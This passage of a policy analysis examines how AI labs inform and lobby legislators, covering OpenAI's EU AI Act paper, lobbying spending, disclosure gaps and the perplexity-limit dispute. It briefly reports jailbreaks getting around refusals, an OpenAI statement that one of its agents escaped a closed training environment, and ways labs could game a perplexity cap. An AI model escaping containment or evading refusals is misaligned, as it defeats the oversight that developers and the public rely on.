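This kind of access depends partly on status. One of Wei's interviewees said that elected officials want to be close to "the cool tech CEO", and another described an executive whose many friendships gave the company more influence. Academics told the Associated Press that members of Congress listen more readily to well-known technology companies than to impartial experts. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, described how hard it is to be heard over industry lobbying.

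Labs also demonstrate their products. On March 31, 2023, OpenAI showed European Commission officials ChatGPT's safety features, according to *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), published in TIME. The company told them that instructing the model could make it refuse to explain how to create dangerous substances. Researchers had already shown that users could get around such refusals with carefully worded prompts, a technique called jailbreaking. A demonstration can save an official from testing the product herself, but it covers only the prompts the company picks, so it gives her little idea of how often a determined user would get around the refusals.

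Perrigo learned of this meeting from the Commission's record, which TIME obtained through a freedom of information request. Congress is exempt from the US Freedom of Information Act, so a reporter has no similar right to see a House office's notes of a briefing.

### OpenAI's paper on the EU AI Act

The same documents show that OpenAI followed a briefing with a policy paper. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels. The employees worried that the draft AI Act would classify general-purpose systems as "high risk" and so subject them to strict rules on transparency, traceability and human oversight. An official familiar with the meeting told TIME that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". Three months later, the company sent a seven-page paper to officials at the Commission, which had proposed the law, and at the Council, where member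 governments were negotiating it.

The paper gave them specific objections to the draft, examples and proposed remedies. Officials could have worked these out themselves, but they would have needed to think through how each clause applied to a technology that few of them had used. Perrigo compared the requests with the text that the European Parliament approved on June 14, 2023:

- OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not inherently high risk. Parliament's text dropped earlier wording that suggested they were. It gave foundation models, meaning powerful systems trained on large amounts of data, a shorter list of duties that included risk assessments and disclosures about copyrighted training material.
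- The company asked legislators to scrap an amendment that would have made a system high risk if its text or images could pass for human work. The amendment did not appear in Parliament's text.
- It wanted exceptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions. Parliament's text exempted systems that have no material effect on decisions. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, said this "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".
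- It also asked for permission to update systems quickly for safety reasons without first going through a long official assessment. Perrigo does not report what happened to this request.

TIME called this the final text, but Parliament still had to negotiate with the Council. The Act the EU adopted in 2024 kept separate duties for general-purpose models and an exemption for systems that do not materially influence decisions. It also imposed extra testing and reporting duties on the most powerful models.

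OpenAI got much of what it asked for, but we can't conclude from this that the paper was the reason. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for the same basic approach, which would place the strictest duties on companies that put AI to a high-risk use. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 also changed what legislators knew about the technology and how much they cared about it. The paper was not public for nine months, so civil society groups could not answer its arguments while officials were considering them.

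Labs make other documents public from the start. In 2023, Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments about its safety practices. Some of Wei's interviewees worried that such documents set the starting point for regulation. A legislator who borrows from one saves drafting time and gets rules that at least one company says it can follow. The company gets a law that requires little more than it already does. One interviewee, a former congressional aide, added that large companies may welcome such a law because it forces competitors to meet the same standard.

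Labs also affect what legislators know by leaving information out of their papers. Interviewees complained that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that companies were withholding details of their training data. They also said companies shared hand-picked examples of responsible use, which can make regulation look less necessary.

### Suggested bill text

Draft text saves legislators' staff the most work, because they would otherwise have to write it themselves. Hillier writes in *Capitol Hill Climbing*, a newsletter about AI lobbying, that lobbyists give aides policy briefs, suggest changes to technical definitions and draft legislation. They also tell their clients which members are friendly and which committees are likely to have friendly members in the next Congress. A company can use what its lobbyists learn from giving this help to decide whom to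 help next.

Small changes to a definition can have large effects. One of Wei's interviewees described industry attempts to raise the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act. A compute threshold sets how much computation can be used to train a model before it counts as advanced and faces stricter rules. Raising a threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations would let a company use ten times as much computation before those rules covered its model. An aide without technical training could easily mistake this for a minor correction.

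Lobbyists have the most reason to offer text to a bill's sponsors and to the committee staff who can insert it. A published bill doesn't list who suggested each line, so many attempts become public only when someone involved objects. Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, describes an attempt from outside frontier AI policy in *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). It reports that Meta tried to add language to the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act that would have given the industry complete immunity from legal claims over child safety and privacy.

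### The trip to Austin

In May 2026, the ITI Institute flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas, for three days of tours, dinners and briefings. The institute belongs to the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association that lobbies for a federal AI law that would override state ones. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026), an article on the news site Sludge, reports that the aides met executives from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. The aides did not have to arrange or pay for these meetings.

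The travelers included senior counsels on the House Energy and Commerce subcommittee that oversees AI and an aide to the Republican whip, Tom Emmer. The legislative directors for Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, who help lead the House Democrats' AI task force, also went. The list fits Hall and Deardorff's prediction that lobbyists favor offices with some control over the agenda. It is weaker evidence on whether lobbyists favor allies, since the aides came from both parties and their employers did not all share ITI's views. The institute posted a photo of the group on X, and Shaw identified some of its members, but neither the post nor Shaw's report includes a transcript of the briefings.

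On June 4, four days after the aides came home, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft. The tech trade group ITI praised it, while Public Citizen, a consumer watchdog, condemned its limits on states' power.

The timing is poor evidence of influence, though it looks suspicious. Congressional staff don't write 269 pages in four days, so most of the draft must have existed before anyone left for Austin. ITI also had good reason to invite people who were already working on AI legislation, so a bill might well have appeared soon after the trip even if the aides had learned nothing there. Shaw's headline describes the travelers as drafting the bill, and the subcommittee's counsels may have helped write it, but Emmer, Lieu and Foushee did not sponsor it.

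The draft's contents don't show whether the trip influenced it either. The draft would bar states from adopting new AI regulations for three years, which suits ITI. It would also require large developers to undergo outside safety audits twice a year, although ITI and its members had lobbied for voluntary standards. To show that the trip made a difference, someone would need drafts from before and after it, with changes that matched what the companies said in Austin. Even then, the same companies could have made the same requests in Washington.

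### Money for researchers and technical staff

Some of the information that legislators get from universities and think tanks also depends on industry money. Wei's interviewees said that companies fund university labs and research centers, endow professorships, pay for professors' time away from teaching and appoint friendly academics to advisory boards. Several thought that think tanks were open to similar influence. One AI ethics researcher recalled asking a group of critics of corporate influence at a conference how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and finding that a large share had.

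A company can benefit without changing anyone's mind. The former congressional aide told Wei that companies can back people whose sincere beliefs "happen to line up with theirs". This works like a legislative subsidy, except that the company supports an expert instead of a legislator. The support gives the expert more time and a bigger platform to say what she would have said anyway. A legislator who consults her gets advice from someone who seems to have no stake in the outcome. A legislator who doesn't know who paid for the work can't allow for the funder's interests, and the public can't either unless the expert or her institution discloses the funding.

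Companies can also pay for technical staff in government, including through fellowships. The former aide thought that offices with more technical expertise were somewhat less likely to support the most extreme regulation. That might reflect the funders' bias, or people who understand a technology might propose fewer unworkable rules. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the more moderate rule is sometimes better.

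### What the companies spend on lobbying

Quarterly federal lobbying reports are the main public record of this activity. The table's 2025 figures for the four larger companies come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) provides the figures for the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI's figure for early 2025. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) provides Anthropic's 2025 total and most of the second-quarter figures. Nvidia's second-quarter figure comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026), and Meta's third-quarter figure from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

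| Federal lobbying, $ millions | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.29 | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 |
| Google (Alphabet in 2025) | 13.10 | 2.9 | 3.57 | — |
| Microsoft | 9.36 | — | 2.69 | — |
| Nvidia | 4.9 | — | 1.25 | — |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.97 | — |
| OpenAI | 0.56 (Q1 only) | 1.0 | 1.2 | — |

Dashes mark figures that these articles do not give separately. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, puts combined third-quarter spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, up 23% from the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, while the figures in the table add up to $4.4 million. POGO evidently counts differently, so its total shows that spending rose but can't be used to work out the missing figures. Issue One's second-quarter figures are also higher than the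 table's for two companies, at $5.3 million for Alphabet and about $3 million for Microsoft.

Anthropic and OpenAI still spend much less on lobbying than Meta, but their spending has grown quickly. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Its second-quarter spending alone would cover a year's median pay for about 25 House legislative assistants. Issue One counts 324 lobbyists working for the six companies that quarter, including 31 from firms that represent at least two of them. That is about one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, though many presumably have other clients too.

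The forms cover subjects well beyond AI risk. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI listed copyright, cybersecurity, privacy, and cloud computing and infrastructure. Anthropic's first-quarter list included export controls, energy and several topics from its dispute with the Pentagon over acceptable uses of its models. In the second quarter it added AI safety standards, health care and funding for the Energy Department's Genesis Mission. Meta listed privacy, encryption, children's online safety, AI transparency and energy. Google lobbied on children's safety, copyright, chips and workforce training, while Microsoft's subjects included education, tax, trade, patents and cloud computing. Nvidia focused on export controls in the first quarter. Gold reports that by the third quarter, AI labs were also lobbying on antitrust.

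### What the disclosure forms leave out

Companies and lobbying firms file reports called LD-2s under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. Hillier's *Feeling the Elephant* shows how little one of these reports can reveal. In the last quarter of 2024, Microsoft paid West Front Strategies $60,000, and the firm's three lobbyists on the account included former aides to Democratic and Republican senators. A single entry on the form covers AI, cloud computing, supply chain security, privacy, government surveillance and the law on websites' liability for what users post. A reader can't tell how much of the money or time went to AI, or what the lobbyists said about it.

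The forms also don't list which legislators the lobbyists met. Anthropic's second-quarter report, for example, lists contact with both chambers of Congress, the White House and the Commerce and Treasury departments, but no individuals. Researchers therefore can't use the forms to test whether labs mainly help allies, as the subsidy theory predicts, or uncommitted legislators, as persuasion theories predict. Searching the forms by topic can also mislead, because "safety" may refer to children on social media or to AI that escapes human control, and Hillier found that most mentions of preemption before mid-2025 concerned financial institutions.

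Much of the cost of an information subsidy never appears on the disclosure form. The Act counts research as lobbying only if the company intends, when it does the work, to use it in contacts with officials. A lab that tests a model for dangerous abilities before release need not report what the tests cost, even if it later uses the results in a briefing. The Act's definition of a lobbying contact also excludes committee testimony and written answers to an official's request for specific information. If an aide emails a lab a technical question, the lab might reply with a useful memo that does not appear on any disclosure form.

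Speeches, articles and advertisements aimed at the public mostly fall outside the Act as well. One of Wei's interviewees mentioned a $25 million advertising campaign by TechNet, a trade association, about good uses of AI. For comparison, TechNet reported $440,000 in federal lobbying for the second quarter of 2026.

Lobbying totals leave out election spending too. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) finds that AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors, before the 2026 midterms. OpenAI and Anthropic together reported less than $6 million in lobbying for the first half of that year. Election spending does not provide legislators with research or drafting, but it may affect how they receive the companies' advice.

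### The labs' case for doing it

The labs can reasonably defend supplying this information because they know their systems better than anyone else, and legislators will write rules whether or not the labs talk to them. If the labs kept quiet, Congress would know less about unreleased models and might pass requirements that are impossible to meet or that miss the main danger. Officials also ask for help. OpenAI told TIME that EU policymakers had requested its 2022 paper and that its comments drew on its experience deploying GPT-3. Wei and colleagues are concerned about regulatory capture but agree that some industry participation is desirable because it gives government technical expertise and a better understanding of the industry.

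Labs sometimes support stricter rules. In July 2026, Lehane said that OpenAI was backing a Massachusetts proposal to make the largest developers do more to identify catastrophic risks, and Anthropic supported it too. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but that is an overstatement. The companies might be sincerely concerned about catastrophic risks, or they might prefer one set of rules that they can already meet to dozens of different state laws.

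The defense is strongest for private information, which legislators can't get elsewhere. It is weaker for background research, since a university or a congressional agency could explain how a language model works. It also doesn't justify keeping so much of the help confidential. A lab could publish the slides it shows legislators and list the offices it briefs, while holding back details that would help attackers or competitors.

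Confidentiality makes it harder for others to correct a one-sided account. The former aide in Wei's study recalled that a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked against cybercrime to testify at a hearing. Their testimony mixed "genuinely helpful information" with points that served the company. An outside expert who heard it could have pointed out which was which, but in a private briefing the aide has to work that out alone.

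## Which AI risks the theory says will get attention

A lab can't help legislators with every danger AI might pose, so it has to choose. In Hall and Deardorff's theory, free help advances an issue when a legislator already wants to work on it. The lab therefore has to consider who in Congress cares about a risk, what the help would cost, and what kind of law might result.

### When helping pays

Let c be what an hour of help on some risk costs the lab, p the progress toward a law that the hour produces, and v the value to the lab of each unit of progress. The lab gains from helping when

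p × v > c

Information costs the lab little to provide when it has already done the research for its own purposes, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. Progress per hour is high when strong allies sit on the committee that handles the subject. The value to the lab is positive if the likely remedy would bring it government contracts or hold back its competitors, and negative if the remedy would cost it money or delay its products.

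When v is negative, the lab has no reason to help the bill pass, but it may help a legislator who prefers a milder bill on the same subject. Legislators vote on remedies rather than risks, so a lab can draw attention to a danger and still oppose the law that would do the most to address it.

The table applies these conditions to eight risks. The entries are judgments, and a reader could reasonably change several of them.

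| Risk | Can labs inform cheaply? | Does the likely remedy suit them? | House committees likely to hold allies | Funded groups on the other side | Expected effect of labs' help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign competition and chip exports | Yes | Mostly | Foreign Affairs, Armed Services | Chipmakers such as Nvidia, on export controls | Raises attention |
| Cyber and biological misuse | Yes, from their own tests | Yes, unless release needs approval | Homeland Security, Intelligence | Developers of open models, on limits to release | Raises attention, favors mild remedies |
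| Loss of control | Partly | Depends on the lab | Few, though Science has some | Investors against rules, safety groups for them | Varies by lab |
| Child safety | Yes, but the data may embarrass them | Rarely | Energy and Commerce | Parents' and children's groups | Lowers attention or favors mild remedies |
| Job loss | Partly, from usage data | Training does, limits on automation don't | Education and Workforce | Labor unions | Steers attention to training |
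| Copyright | Yes, but it would reveal their training data | No | Judiciary | Film, music and publishing companies | Lowers attention |
| Energy use | Yes | Yes for shortages, no for pollution | Energy and Commerce | Environmental groups | Presents the risk as a shortage |
| Concentration of power | Yes, but at their own expense | No | Judiciary | Smaller companies, consumer groups | Lowers attention |

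Foreign competition should get the most attention. An argument that America might lose to China takes little research, legislators of both parties already worry about it, and one of the suggested remedies is to regulate labs less. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri criticizes this remedy in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that dismantling AI oversight makes a country safer by letting it dominate the technology. Another remedy, export controls on chips, suits a lab that competes with Chinese developers much better than it suits a company that sells the chips.

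For misuse, a lab's incentives depend largely on who has to comply with the rules. Making DNA suppliers screen their orders costs a lab nothing, but requiring an agency to approve each model before release could cost it months of sales. The theory therefore predicts that labs will talk readily about hackers and bioweapons and will prefer rules that others have to comply with, such as DNA suppliers.

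Loss of control means people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. Labs have the best evidence on it because they run their most capable systems internally before anyone else can use them. But a legislator who took the danger seriously might want to slow the labs down. A lab that expects to meet strict safety rules more easily than its competitors might accept being slowed down, but a lab that depends on rapid releases would not.

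The prediction covers only the effect of the labs' help. Voters, journalists and other groups also put risks on the agenda, as they have with child safety. According to Axios, Meta often faces scrutiny from both parties over its lack of protections for children online. That interest did not depend on the labs' help, and they would probably have preferred less of it. The theory still helps explain what came next, when Meta reportedly tried to add a grant of legal immunity to a children's safety bill.

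### What lobbying filings can confirm

Companies listed export controls, cybersecurity, copyright, child safety and energy in their filings for the second quarter of 2026, which matches parts of the table. Axios did not include labor markets or concentration of power among the main subjects it picked out, but its lists are incomplete.

The filings list the subjects a company lobbied on but not the positions it took. Meta lists child safety because Congress keeps proposing rules about it, and OpenAI presumably lists copyright because it wants permission to train on protected works. Anthropic had long wanted tighter export controls on chips, but the export controls of June 2026 applied to its own models, so some of its lobbying on the subject may have been against controls.

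### What companies asked the White House for

Public comments show which way commenters want policy to go. In February 2025 the White House science office asked for advice on an AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy, and later published 10,068 responses. For *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model to sort all the responses and read 45 closely, including those from 16 large technology companies.

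The researchers first used two models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, to classify comments by type of author and by "worldview". The six worldviews were accelerationist, responsible AI advocate, open AI innovator, safety advocate, public interest AI and national security hawk. The models' labels matched about 99% of the time for author type and 85% for worldview. The researchers then ran the full set through Gemini, which was cheaper, and corrected some errors by hand. After discarding 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or vague, they had 16 from "Big Tech", 249 from "Small Tech" and 9,318 from "civil society".

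Nearly all the companies stressed American leadership, national security and innovation. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon leaned toward speed and light regulation, while Microsoft and IBM emphasized trust more but preferred voluntary standards. The companies rarely mentioned discrimination by algorithms, though groups such as the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights asked for regular bias audits and ways for people to seek redress. Apart from Anthropic, the companies did little to advocate for safety.

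Energy came up as the table predicts. Anthropic projected that by 2027 training a single frontier model would need about five gigawatts of power, and Amazon asked for new transmission lines and power plants. Civil society commenters raised environmental harm instead, in a set of 463 deeply skeptical comments that also included complaints about lost jobs and claims that AI training steals creative work. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the final plan promised faster permits for data centers, partly through weaker environmental rules, and went further than commenters had suggested. Corporate requests therefore can't fully explain the policy, and the administration evidently had its own reasons.

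Copyright had well-funded advocates on both sides. OpenAI and Google asked for the right to train on copyrighted material as fair use, and PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* reports that the entertainment industry objected. Tech Brew's *Everybody has opinions on Trump’s forthcoming AI Action Plan* (2025) names Paul McCartney among the people who wrote or co-signed comments. A legislator who wants to defend musicians can therefore get free help from their industry, but one worried about biased hiring software will find such help harder to get.

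Anthropic presented even its safety requests in terms of national security. It wanted the law to require testing if evidence showed that models posed critical national security risks, and it asked for tighter controls on chips and on exports of some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A lab looking for allies would do this, because many more members of Congress work on defense than on AI alignment.

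The comments fit the predictions fairly well, but they are a weak test. The White House had asked how to sustain American leadership, so companies that wrote about American leadership were answering the question. Washington Technology's *Inside industry’s wishlist for a new national AI strategy* (2025) says that many submissions matched the administration's optimistic, pro-industry position. The same companies might have stressed other risks to a different government.

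The categories are also a problem. "Civil society" includes individuals, universities and governments, but also JPMorgan and every trade association, even those that represent technology companies. The researchers also told Gemini to label any comment that stressed American leadership in an international context as coming from a national security hawk, and this instruction guarantees some of the pattern they found. IFP, a think tank, has put the recommendations from the same comments into a searchable database, so other researchers could repeat the analysis with their own categories.

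### Safety research as an argument against rules

Labs can also accept that a risk is real and use safety research to argue that nobody yet knows enough to write a law about it. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines this use of research. It borrows two ideas from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 described how programmers used code to reduce the burden of complying with copyright law. A "mechanism of avoidance" makes an existing law harder to enforce or puts an activity outside its scope. A "mechanism of change" affects which laws legislators adopt.

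Encryption protects users' messages, but it can also serve as a mechanism of avoidance, because a company that can't read the messages can't hand them over when a court asks. Yew and Judge treat tests of dangerous abilities as a mechanism of change. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "nascency" of such tests "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early" in his 2024 response to California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models. OpenAI had told the US government in 2023 that it should help these "nascent" methods mature. A legislator who accepts this argument may take the risk seriously and still let the labs measure it.

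Google made a similar argument about privacy. It told EU officials that developers should prioritize privacy-enhancing technologies, and that doing so would make it hard to show that they met the draft AI Act's dataset requirements.

Yew and Judge show that a protective technology can also help a company resist regulation. They do not claim that the technologies fail to protect people or that the companies are insincere, and they do not establish that a technology changed any particular law. Amodei's point may also have been correct, because a law that locked in a poor test in 2024 could have been useless by 2026. Anthropic's position shifted the following year, when it told the White House that the law should require tests if evidence showed critical national security risks.

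### Risks that labs have little reason to study

For some risks, labs may have no finished research to give lawmakers. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, argue that this is true of deskilling, the loss of human abilities through reliance on AI, and of addiction to AI systems. They searched for keywords in the technical documents that seven US and Chinese developers published about their models between 2022 and 2025. Discrimination and harmful content appeared from early on, and cyberattacks and weapons got more attention in the last two years, but deskilling and addiction got little.

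Research papers showed the same gap. Of about 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, over 2,000 dealt with AI safety, but only 10 concerned threats to thinking and mental health. Chalkidis and Søgaard found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling.

They suggest that one reason is commercial. Users want a product that doesn't insult them or give false answers, so a developer benefits from fixing those problems, but it has no obvious reason to persuade people to use the product less. They also point out that a violent image is easier to identify than a slow decline in someone's critical thinking, and that academics tend to follow the industry's research. They acknowledge that these explanations rest heavily on their own perceptions.

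Commercial interests probably don't explain the whole gap. Chalkidis and Søgaard also searched the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, which is known for criticism of AI companies, and found that research on false information dominated there too. Critics of the industry have no commercial reason to neglect addiction, so the difficulty of measuring it is probably part of the cause. Keyword searches can also miss papers that use other terms. Whatever the cause, an aide looking for evidence would still find much less on deskilling than on cyberattacks.

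### The dispute over catastrophic risk

The theory's prediction is less clear for catastrophic risk, because people disagree about whether labs gain from discussing it. Some critics think that labs stress distant dangers to draw attention away from present harms, or to justify rules that smaller competitors can't afford. Others reply that warning people about a product is unlikely to help sell it, and that labs have more reason to play the danger down.

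If labs use catastrophic risk as a distraction, we should expect them to ask for strict rules on future systems and exemptions for the products they sell now. OpenAI did roughly this in its 2023 post on the governance of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever warned against applying "similar standards to technology far below this bar", according to The Decoder. The request could have had a sensible reason, since nuclear-style inspections would be excessive for simple software such as a spelling checker, but it would also have exempted ChatGPT.

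The distraction should also show up in legislation. *AI Safety* (2024) compares the EU AI Act's first draft, from April 2021, with the text that negotiators debated in December 2023. In the draft, "safety" mostly referred to people's health and rights. By 2023 it referred more to the AI itself, and the paper concludes that harms to people had arguably become a lower priority. The change in wording is weak evidence for that, because the Act still regulates AI in hiring, education and policing. The Act also gave the makers of the most powerful models extra duties, so if labs hoped to avoid regulation by talking about catastrophe, they didn't succeed in Europe.

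The second suspicion is that labs want to burden their rivals. *Law Proofing the Future* makes the general argument that rules written for one technology tend to protect established companies, because those companies have the most to gain from influencing the details. If this motive explains the labs' warnings, large labs should support expensive rules that also cover smaller firms. Anthropic's request for export limits on model weights partly fits, since such limits would restrict companies that publish their weights, such as Meta, and have little effect on Anthropic.

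SB 1047 fits less well. It would have required documentation and reviews for a narrow class of advanced models from the largest companies, so small competitors had little to fear from it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, notes that large parts of the industry fought the bill anyway. It contrasts this opposition with the labs' cooperation with the government's AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute in August 2024. The subsidy theory would predict this difference whatever the labs privately believe, because a voluntary agreement burdens them less than a legal duty.

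If labs prefer to play down catastrophic risk, the theory predicts that they will say little about it to a government that wants growth. Most labs did say little about it in 2025. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, went further and asked the White House to protect developers from rules "based on speculative fear", as Carvão and colleagues report.

Many people outside the companies share the worry, which would be odd if labs had invented it for commercial reasons. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler et al., 2026) cites the International AI Safety Report and the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, in which leading scientists and executives ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A legislator can't tell from the signatures how likely the danger is, and some of the signers run AI companies. But scientists with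 no product to sell have little reason to distract Congress from present harms.

No single motive explains OpenAI's record. It called for superintelligence rules in 2023, pressed for speed in March 2025, and returned to superintelligence in November 2026. In the November statement, OpenAI said that one of its AI agents had got out of a closed training environment, and that in September the company had responded by temporarily halting both training and tests of its strongest models. It said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". An action that hurts a company's competitive position is better evidence of concern than a speech, but only OpenAI knows how much the pause hurt it.

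Of the three views, the one that says labs play down the danger is the best fit for the industry's 2025 comments as a whole. Anthropic is an exception, and its proposals would serve both a sincere concern and a commercial interest. Legislators can act without settling a lab's motives, because a lab could exaggerate a real danger or sincerely believe in one that doesn't exist.

### Measuring capability by perplexity

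Late in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about how to measure the danger. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on November 30, Altman and Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They wanted labs to agree on the limits and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved.

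They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is a score of how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Researchers then test it on text that it hasn't seen. If qᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next at position i, and there are N tokens, then

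loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln qᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Better prediction means lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum allowed perplexity.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the idea the week before and published the company's own scores. This was valuable private information, and Pachocki acknowledged that it gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

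Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's scores in return and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it works poorly as the basis for a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. A limit on loss would miss much of what makes a model capable, and labs could get around it by doing more reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also concerned that labs could spend the time under a limit finding better ways to train models.

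OpenAI's own data support the first objection. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capabilities index. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity would have blocked the larger GPT-4.5 but allowed most of OpenAI's progress in that time. The limit would have mattered more in 2026, because pretraining began improving quickly again with GPT-5.3.

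In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit on perplexity might miss. Among reasoning models with published weights, models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true at the leading labs, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov thinks that is far from certain, especially if labs had no other way to improve their models.

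Labs could also game the measure, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to real text containing that letter. A milder version would be harder to spot. If the model with a perplexity of 4 assigned a probability of one in a billion to one token in every hundred and otherwise stayed the same, its perplexity would rise to about 4.9, and it would pass a floor of 4.5 that the original model fails.

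Larsen and colleagues still favor a limit, provided a competent third party enforces it. They think auditors could catch crude tricks by inspecting the training data and code, and that labs could improve the standard over time. They share the concern that labs could keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, then use them to advance very quickly once it ended.

The choice of measure affects which danger a legislator sees. Judging danger by perplexity means judging it by general intelligence, which suits someone worried about superintelligence. Perplexity doesn't measure whether a model would help a novice grow a pathogen or keep a lonely teenager talking all night, and two models with the same score could differ on both. Tests of biological knowledge would draw a legislator's attention to misuse instead. Lorica would also track AI's share of the work of building new models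 and whether people are getting better at monitoring it, neither of which perplexity measures.

### How far rivals correct each other

Kaplan's reply shows that rivalry between labs can produce information few congressional aides could provide. Four days after Altman and Brockman's post, a rival lab had explained some of the measure's faults and released its own data. The two sets of scores are still hard to compare, because labs split text into tokens differently and test on different material. An outsider can't easily tell which lab a perplexity limit would restrict first, and so can't tell whether either lab's position serves its own interests.

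Labs have corrected each other on other subjects where their interests conflict. Fortune (2025) compared the submissions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google made to the White House and found that the companies differed in what they wanted. Meta argued that export controls on open models would help China, while Anthropic wanted controls on some model weights. A legislator who reads both learns that the industry has no single view on openness, and each company has a reason to point out weaknesses in the other's case.

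Rivalry helps much less where the companies agree. Google, Meta, OpenAI and several investors all asked for federal law to override state AI laws, while civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation defended the states' work. None of the large companies had much reason to raise algorithmic discrimination, so no rival corrected the omission. As in Libgober and Li's model, hearing from more firms doesn't help a policymaker who expects them all to say the same thing.

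Rivals can also correct each other only if they know what the others have said. Meta had not publicized its comments on the Action Plan when Fortune compared the rest, and outsiders could read them only after the government released the full set in April. Private briefings leave no public record, so if OpenAI briefs one senator and Anthropic another, neither company can correct what the other said.

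## Does lobbyists' information change legislators' views?

Researchers working with several lobbyists have given the lobbyists' information to randomly chosen legislators, withheld it from the rest, and mostly found no effect on the positions legislators take in public. These experiments covered subjects such as veterans' benefits and college funding, and nobody appears to have run one with a frontier lab. The evidence on AI is weaker and consists mainly of hearing transcripts, public statements and a few surveys.

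### Four experiments with lobbyists

For *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) worked with three lobbyists in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. The Southern legislature had low salaries, few staff and four-month sessions, while the Northern one paid well and met all year.

The lobbyist in the South was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who interviewed legislators on his public-access television show. The legislature was considering 16 bills to help veterans. The researchers randomly chose 24 legislators for him to brief and, for each one, four of the 16 bills. He met 22 of them in their offices and took them through research on the four bills chosen for them. The researchers then checked who had cosponsored each bill, a public way of supporting it.

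The three experiments in the North concerned money for colleges and their students. In the first, a private college's lobbyist asked legislators to tweet their support for two budget items and sent each legislator a one-page research sheet on one of the items, chosen at random. According to one sheet, the state had funded only half of the previous year's applications for building grants. The lobbyist did the same the next year, by post as well as email. In the last experiment, the president of a college trade association emailed only about half of the legislators.

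| Experiment | Legislators | Support without the information | Support with it | Estimated effect in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
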